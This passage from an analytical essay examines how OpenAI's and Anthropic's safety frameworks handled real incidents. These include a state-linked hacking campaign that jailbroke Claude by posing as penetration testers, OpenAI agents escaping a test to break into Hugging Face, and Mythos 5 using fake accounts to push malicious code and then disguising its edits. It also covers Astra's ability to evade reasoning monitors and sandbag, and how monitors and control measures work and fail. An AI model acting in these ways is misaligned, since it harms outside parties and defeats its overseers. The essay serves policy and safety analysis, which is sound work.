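Even so, OpenAI could have used the episode as evidence under its framework. Its rule on incremental updates works only if staff notice when a small update has a large effect. In April, staff expected a subtle change and saw good test results, then learned from the public that the effect was large. The same could happen with an update that increases hacking ability. OpenAI did conclude that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but it responded by promising to communicate better and did not change the rule.

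Under the framework's appendix, lying to please a user also counts as evidence against a model's safety. That evidence belongs in a report on safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI had no such report to reopen in April 2025 because it hadn't yet treated any model as High. At most, it could have applied the lesson to the first model that needed one.

### The intrusion campaign

Anthropic detected the hackers, whom it calls GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025 and says the Chinese state sponsored them. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, more cautiously describes a "likely China nexus" group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government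 agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The group built software that divided an attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave each job to an instance of Claude. The work went roughly like this:

1. A person chose the target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and reported back.
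3. A person approved the attack.
4. Claude broke in and collected passwords, and a person approved their use on other machines.
5. Claude searched the victim's databases and sorted the contents by their intelligence value, and a person decided what to steal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the operation's pace, request volume and activity patterns. In one example it gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude worked in a database for two to six hours, and a person worked for five to twenty minutes. If the longer reviews went with the longer jobs, people supplied about 5% of the time or less in both examples, so the overall estimate presumably includes human work elsewhere, such as setting up each attack.

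Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. They relied mostly on standard open-source tools and wrote little malware of their own.

To get around Claude's training, the operators pretended to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defenses. Each small job also looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic's monitoring caught the operators only after they had been active for some time.

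Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. Anthropic resolved the matter informally, and the report it published in November never mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote that the attack had informed its "cyber harm policy frameworks", but didn't name them. It also didn't name the version of Claude involved, so outsiders can't connect the campaign to the determinations on a particular model.

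### A capability without a threshold

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force at the time, had thresholds only for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Cyber operations was the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. This covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", including extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test models before or after release and document notable results alongside its Capability Reports, but set no level at which it would have to do more. It said the right threshold and safeguards weren't yet clear, and that stricter protections might prove unnecessary because the same skills could help defenders.

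The campaign only partly matches that entry. Claude automated much of an intrusion effort against dozens of organizations, but the hackers were stealing information, not trying to destroy anything, and Anthropic detected them. Even if the entry had been a threshold, reasonable people could have disagreed about whether Claude had crossed it.

OpenAI's framework has cyber thresholds, which the company has applied to several models in 2026, so the campaign would have raised a more specific question under it. A model can reach High by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". The human approvals count against "end-to-end", and Anthropic didn't say how well the victims had defended themselves. There would have been a determination to review, even if a reviewer concluded that the model hadn't reached High.

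Anthropic had said it aimed to settle the cyber threshold in a future version of the policy. The current version, 3.4, has four thresholds, none of which covers cyberattacks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. It uses "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Its Frontier Compliance Framework does cover cyberattacks and sets a much lower bar, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage.

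### What an assessor could have learned

The hackers did some of Anthropic's elicitation for it by building scaffolding for long attacks and trying it on real targets, with a strong incentive to make it work. Few laboratory tests are as realistic. The campaign also revealed a specific weakness in Claude, whose fabrications, Anthropic wrote, "remain an obstacle" to fully autonomous attacks. A reassessment could have been triggered when a later model stopped inventing details such as passwords, because there would then be one less reason to think such attacks were still difficult.

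Splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, as the hackers did, could also work for someone seeking help with a biological weapon, who would need many answers anyway. The hackers were detected through the pattern of their activity over time, which is an argument for monitoring across many conversations. Yet by February 2026 Anthropic had given lower priority to the offline monitoring of its biological safeguards. The two kinds of monitoring may differ in important ways, but the campaign was relevant to that decision even though it involved no biology.

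### The case for keeping such events out

The companies have decent reasons to handle these events outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days, and a new Capabilities Report wouldn't have sped up the rollback. OpenAI deliberately sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get the most attention, and it has other safety teams and policies for lesser ones. It argues that for subtle problems like a change in tone, it often learns what matters to people from real-world use.

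Misuse cases are also numerous. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in the malware catalogue Malpedia, lists 37 of Anthropic's codes for threat groups under the company's September 2026 threat report and one under its November 2025 report. If Anthropic had to reopen a determination for every group it banned, the reviews would soon become a formality.

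The objection is that a framework limited in this way misses most of the available evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. I think he is right, and this matters a lot for reassessment. There is no publicly known case of anyone killing thousands of people with the help of an AI model, so most of what companies can learn about how their tests and safeguards perform in practice comes from smaller failures. The staff who maintain the determinations may well read the postmortems and threat reports, but they don't have to say whether anything in them changes their minds.

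OpenAI's framework has a reassessment trigger for its scope, which could bring in new kinds of harm. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically "or when we learn significant new information". The GPT-4o episode could have met this condition, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced such a review afterward.

A company could fix this without setting a threshold for every harm. It could add a paragraph to each postmortem or threat report, naming any determination the event bears on and stating whether that determination still holds. Most bans would bear on none, and a single sentence could cover dozens of them. For the espionage campaign, Anthropic would have had to identify the model and say what the attack implied for its other safeguards.

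The law now covers some events like these. If a similar campaign happened today, the EU Code of Practice might require a report to the AI Office within five days and an update to the Model Report. OpenAI's compliance document and Google's framework also cover harmful manipulation, though it isn't obvious that ordinary flattery would count under either.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, mainly because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security. In outside testing, the model was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that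 the testers thought would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system, and it couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations to find and fix flaws in important software. Version 2.2 of the policy had suggested considering such tiered access for models with advanced cyber capabilities, but Anthropic had dropped that passage by April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision to limit access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's risk assessment under the policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

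Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, disagreed about the footnote. One reading was that the policy had failed to gate the release. A commenter argued instead that the model posed a specific threat that called for a limited release, a different danger from that of an overly powerful general intelligence. Both readings can be true. Anthropic was careful when its policy didn't require it, which counts in its favor, but a policy for severe risks has a large gap if it doesn't cover the main reason for withholding a model.

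The gap matters more when a company loosens a restriction. Anthropic said in April that before loosening the restriction it would need safeguards able to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try them on a less risky model. In June it invited about 150 more organizations to join Project Glasswing, whose partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The same month Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had blocks on high-risk biology and hacking tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 was available to a few trusted partners without those blocks. Anthropic used the same arrangement for version 5.1, and in October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

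This seems a sensible way to release a dangerous tool. But the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require Anthropic to determine that Fable 5's hacking safeguards were good enough, or to reassess them if someone got past them. When Amazon researchers got past them in June, Anthropic suspended the model because of a government order rather than its own policy.

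## OpenAI in summer 2026: the Hugging Face incident and the Critical rating for Astra

Two events in summer 2026 involved OpenAI's thresholds for hacking ability. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI found it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a different model it was preparing for release.

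The Astra rating was a capability determination on a new model, based on tests and expert judgment. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause work, monitor more of it and promise a new framework, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly reopened any determination on the models involved. The rating and the break-in are easy to confuse because OpenAI announced many of its new controls at the same time.

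| Date (2026) | What happened | Who decided, as far as OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert points to agents misusing OpenAI's network, and the test continues | On-call response staff |
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in | Nobody named |
| August 7 | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra | "We" |
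| August 18 | OpenAI describes its pauses and new controls | "We" |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Nobody named; the report describes review by the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its large training run | "We" |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | "We" |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra | "We" |

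### The break-in

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. An internal research model, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, but never meant to release it. Sol, which customers were already using, played a smaller part.

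OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behavior largely to tasks that the models couldn't solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were supposed to work alone left messages in a shared software service, got onto the internet through it and looked for the answers at Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a first foothold to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

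OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken over the shared service with administrator powers. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on July 7. The response leaders hadn't grasped what the messages meant, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI noticed the wider problem only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion.

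OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but they weren't running during these tests. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. That is an admission that OpenAI misjudged the model's capabilities, although the company doesn't appear to have recorded its judgment as a determination.

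OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior.

### The models that did it

OpenAI has published no rating for the research model, so there may have been no rating to reopen. But the framework covers sufficiently capable agents even if only staff use them, and OpenAI (2026) described the research model in its first disclosure as "even more capable" than Sol. The Midas Project and Encode thought this internal model had met the Critical threshold.

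OpenAI's technical report gives them some support. It concludes that autonomous agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". A model can reach Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attacks on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

There are reasonable replies. The framework rates individual models, while the incident involved many agents sharing their discoveries. The agents also got in with the help of login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, so people can disagree about how hardened the target was. A rating would also have had little practical effect, since by the end of July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives and locked away the weights.

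A rating would still have been useful as a precedent. OpenAI is likely to train other models for persistence and teamwork, and outsiders don't know whether a model that behaved as this one did would count as High or Critical.

Sol is the more important case because it stayed on the market. Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks, ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI had rated Sol High before the incident. On August 7, OpenAI repeated the High rating without saying whether it had checked the rating against the events of July.

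High may well be the right rating for Sol. Hugging Face's systems blocked one Sol agent's attempt to extend its access. But the incident raised a question about elicitation, because agents that shared their work probably got further than they would have alone. If OpenAI had tested Sol only as a single agent, its tests may have understated what a customer could do by running many copies together, which would have been a good reason to reassess the rating.

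OpenAI came closer to reassessing Sol's safeguards. In September, it wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. In preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with the instructions and software its customers get. These results are reassuring about Sol as people use it. But OpenAI mentioned them only in passing, in an announcement about Astra, and didn't connect them to Sol's Safeguards Report.

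On July 28 OpenAI said that once it finished its review, it would go over the matter with the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee "under our Preparedness Framework". The technical report says that the investigation and the fixes "have been subject to review" through the company's governance processes. It describes what the two bodies do, but not what either concluded. They may have reconsidered the ratings in private.

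METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior separately. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity, and that they had to analyze the transcripts with a model that had taken part. Someone pointed out in reply that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more information when their first access proved too limited. The investigators studied why the agents misbehaved, so their work was no substitute for a review of the ratings.

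OpenAI applied most of what it learned to later models, so this is mainly a case of forward application. For example, it built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model can attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI presented the result as good news about Astra, but it was also new evidence about Sol. A framework with a working reassessment trigger would have required OpenAI to state what that evidence meant for Sol's safeguards.

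### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI based its August 7 statement about Astra on test results from "the past few days" and expert assessments, but gave no scores.

Even so, the doubt led OpenAI to immediately pause any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, start monitoring all its use of Astra with tools, and step up testing of the safeguards. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test the model. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

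OpenAI therefore began applying many of the protections for a Critical model 25 days before it decided that it had one. This head start is the best argument for using "cannot rule out" as a trigger. Proving that a model can break into many well-defended systems takes weeks of expert work, and a company that waits for proof leaves the model under weaker controls in the meantime. A company that acts on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong loses some time.

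The phrase sets no clear standard, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the scores at which it can no longer rule out Critical ability. A few days of test results were enough for it to say this about Astra, but it made no similar statement about the research model, which had broken into a real company. This is probably because OpenAI was about to release Astra and had to decide how to protect it, whereas it had already shut the research model down. That is understandable, but it suggests that OpenAI acts on such doubt mainly when a launch requires a decision.

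OpenAI may also have had earlier evidence about Astra. The company has repeatedly said that Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but according to the technical report, agents from another internal model "from the same family" regained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems on July 19. OpenAI says this was a distinct model with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. Keys and code left over from the earlier break-in also made the agents' task easier. Still, two closely related models might share much of their hacking ability, and OpenAI didn't mention the episode when it explained its doubts about Astra 19 days later.

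### The pauses

On August 18, OpenAI described how it had slowed down:

- It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller runs and tested its safeguards.
- A significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to more secure environments.

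The large run restarted on August 28, ten days after this account and four days before the Critical rating. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause are not fully consistent. Its August 18 post cites both the break-in and Astra as reasons for slowing down. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On September 1, it wrote that it had paused certain training after the incident to harden its systems. Both events probably contributed. The reason for the pause matters for judging the framework, because a pause over Astra would show the Critical threshold working as intended, while the framework did not clearly require a pause over the break-in.

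Fortune also reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, and that its framework committed it to pausing development. But OpenAI was still saying only that Astra "may" have reached the threshold, and it continued some Astra training and testing under tighter controls throughout August. When it rated the model Critical, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never said publicly that it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, so the duty to halt never clearly applied.

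OpenAI gave up a lot by slowing down, so it seems unfair to accuse it of dodging the rule. But a company in more of a hurry could follow the same sequence without pausing anything, just by keeping the rating at "cannot rule out" until its safeguards were ready.

### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation spent on running the monitored model, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

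Staff have 30 minutes from receiving an alert to dismiss a serious alarm or pause the work. OpenAI aims to send the alert within half an hour after its monitors detect a problem, so about an hour can pass between detection and a pause. The agents took up to 13 hours to extend their control at Hugging Face, so a pause within an hour could have made a big difference.

Speed wasn't the only problem in June, because the on-call staff knew which test had caused the alert and let it continue. The more valuable part of the new rule is that staff must now show that an alarm is false to keep a run going, whereas before they had to show that the run was dangerous to stop it. This follows the same logic as "cannot rule out", but adds a deadline.

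None of this is in the Preparedness Framework yet. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggested that the bigger test would be whether the next version made the emergency safeguards permanent. Until OpenAI publishes a version that does, it can cut back its expensive monitoring system without amending the framework.

### The Critical rating

By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence about Astra:

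| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| ExploitBench, on turning known flaws into working attacks | 100% |
| An internal version with 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component | Much higher success than Sol with far less output; Astra also found and used two unknown flaws |
| Expert-led attack on a hardened browser | A working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox |
| Expert-led attack on a hardened operating system | Full control, starting from an ordinary user's account |

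The perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence because OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen some of the material in training, which is why it built the internal version. The expert-led tests match the threshold best, but the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and one browser and one operating system may not count as many. OpenAI must have relied partly on judgment, and it chose the more cautious rating.

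OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Requests that Astra did not refuse would still have to get past separate filters and account monitoring. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It announced that the safeguards were sufficient while it was still carrying out a new round of attacks on them, and released the model two days later. At release, it reported that it had completed new rounds of automated attacks, but a critic could reasonably ask what would have happened if the last tests had gone badly.

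OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in one of its main protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded during sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and Astra generally broke fewer safety rules than Sol. But if Astra were found evading monitors in ordinary use without being told to, OpenAI would have a strong reason to reopen its decision on the safeguards.

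OpenAI has since retested the released model, at least on alignment. According to the September 22 entry in the change log for Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026), the company updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Better tests and a new product are two of the best reasons to revisit a determination, but neither log entry mentions a determination.

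OpenAI has been less open about who made these decisions. Its posts of August 7 and September 1 don't mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or who approved it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, and the researcher Fouad Matin explained the Critical rating to reporters, but that doesn't show that either of them made the decision.

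### Rules for disclosing incidents

In early September OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which agents had filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cited a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behavior.

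On September 16, OpenAI introduced its own disclosure rules and disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the rules. Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI will report a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which usually involve other companies, take longer and have no stated limit. An employee whose case is turned down can take it to senior leadership.

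These rules are more specific than any reassessment trigger in the Preparedness Framework, since they include deadlines and a promise to publish an account of the incident. In one of the six cases, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI disclosed this 13 days after releasing Astra, but the rules as Fried and Sabin describe them didn't require it to say whether the finding affected its judgment of Astra's safeguards.

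On November 18, OpenAI published a broader account of how it manages risk from training to release, with a section on incident response and disclosure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if its monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can also halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of giving an order. The automatic stop is probably more important, because a 35-second switch wouldn't have helped on June 27, when nobody gave the order.

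### The embedded assessors

Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced its first embedded assessors. The July incident is part of the case for having them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model couldn't have caught such a problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This is clearly true of the research model, since OpenAI never planned to release a finished version.

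The terms of both pilots are fairly narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Their access is limited, but they can publicly explain the limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behavior such as deception.

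Chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints from safety researchers that the program fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it didn't meet the pledge, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

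Reassessment depends as much on what the assessors look for as on how much they can see. Apollo's team might well notice if agents left each other messages again. But neither Apollo nor Transluce describes checking OpenAI's capability ratings as part of its job, so if new evidence suggested that a released model belonged at Critical rather than High, it would still be up to OpenAI to reassess it.

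## The July 2026 UK test incident and the reassessment of Claude Mythos 5

About two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic published a Risk Report in August, before it or AISI had finished investigating the attack. The two organizations' findings, published in October, weaken several steps in the report's argument about misaligned models, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether the report's conclusion still holds.

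### What happened in the test

AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses for hacking challenges, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests to measure the most the models could do. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the runs left the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

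In the worst run, Mythos 5 looked up an open-source project's maintainers, submitted malicious code to the project, and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI discovered the activity on July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and it stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no real-world harm, but it thinks harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

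AISI accepted part of the blame. It had set up some runs wrongly, so that the task appeared to the model to have no solution within the exercise, and it hadn't told the model to stay off the wider internet. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The setup doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, though, since the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

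In its first statement, Anthropic treated the incident mainly as a testing problem. It called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Replaying the attack

For AISI's own investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In long runs like this one, software periodically replaces the history of the task with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers edited that summary:

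1. They removed words such as "persona", which wrongly described the maintainer as fictional.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access made up the results of its actions.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was in scope and would harm a real person.

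After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asking a model what it would be wrong to do is an easy way to test it, but here the answers would have been badly misleading about what the model would actually do.

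Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 such arguments that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though any human programmer who uses Claude might have one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Every invalid argument supported continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they concede that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

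Every other model they tested in the replay, except Claude Opus 5.5, also continued the attack at least some of the time. The test is hard because the model starts partway through an attack that Mythos 5 had already begun. The researchers therefore built a second test, with 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model would have to start the attack itself. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

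| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
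| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5, because a model that stops because it can't open an account may continue once it can. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

### Why newer Claude models did better

The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the Claude models released after it looks like a big improvement in training, but it could also mean that the newer models are better at recognizing a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree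 about which is right.

Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published on September 9, 2026, found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate. The assessment's results were less favorable in a hacking challenge with no solution inside the permitted area, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. The size of the improvement evidently depends a lot on the test.

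Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The decision was odd because AISI had found the worst behavior in the previous version.

### How Anthropic's view changed

The September assessment covers four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that an outside company had built for Anthropic. In one of them, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a stolen login to get into a security company's database. Anthropic had written on July 30 that the three incidents known at the time were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September Anthropic took this back. It now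 thought Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that belief, and it regretted basing strong claims about the model's beliefs on what the model wrote.

Anthropic also compared the incidents with its system cards. The June card covers both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already seen a mild form of the problem in Fable 5, which persuaded itself to fix prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The company concluded that the new incidents were more severe than anything in its cards, though not a new kind of misalignment. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe.

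Anthropic reassured readers partly by noting that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal its actions in the four incidents. The UK test, which the September assessment excluded, was worse in both respects. Mythos 5 had edited its activity to make it look innocent, and AISI reported that an agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and that later agents found and followed these instructions.

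Anthropic and AISI both published assessments of the UK incident on October 23, 87 days after AISI discovered the attack. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both organizations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested.

### The argument in the August Risk Report

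Anthropic published its August Risk Report 17 days after AISI discovered the attack. Constantin reports that Anthropic used it to raise its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The UK incident is unlikely to be the reason, because the report covers the period to July 15, ten days before the first unsanctioned action. Anthropic could have included later events, but none of the eight claims in its misalignment argument refers to the UK test. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's analysis of the incident as still under way.

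The incident bears on at least five of the eight claims.

| Claim in the August report | What the investigations add |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Little, since Mythos 5 tried to hide its actions but general network monitoring exposed them |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known flaws led to far more serious actions than Anthropic had seen before |
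| 3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely | Anthropic relies partly on its alignment tests, which missed the severity of this behavior |
| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in some contexts is low | The behavior appeared in long, difficult hacking exercises, a context that pre-release tests hadn't covered well |
| 5. Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated | Some monitoring would have failed |

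The evidence bears most directly on the second claim, that expected harm was low. Anthropic wrote in September that the four incidents had made it rethink how much damage these familiar kinds of misalignment can do. That comes close to addressing the claim, and the UK incident points the same way. Anthropic could have added a sentence on whether expected harm was still low.

The fifth claim depends on catching bad behavior in time. Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier Mythos 5 incident. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed it, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior, but Anthropic built them after the July incidents, so they can't support a judgment about the models as of July 15.

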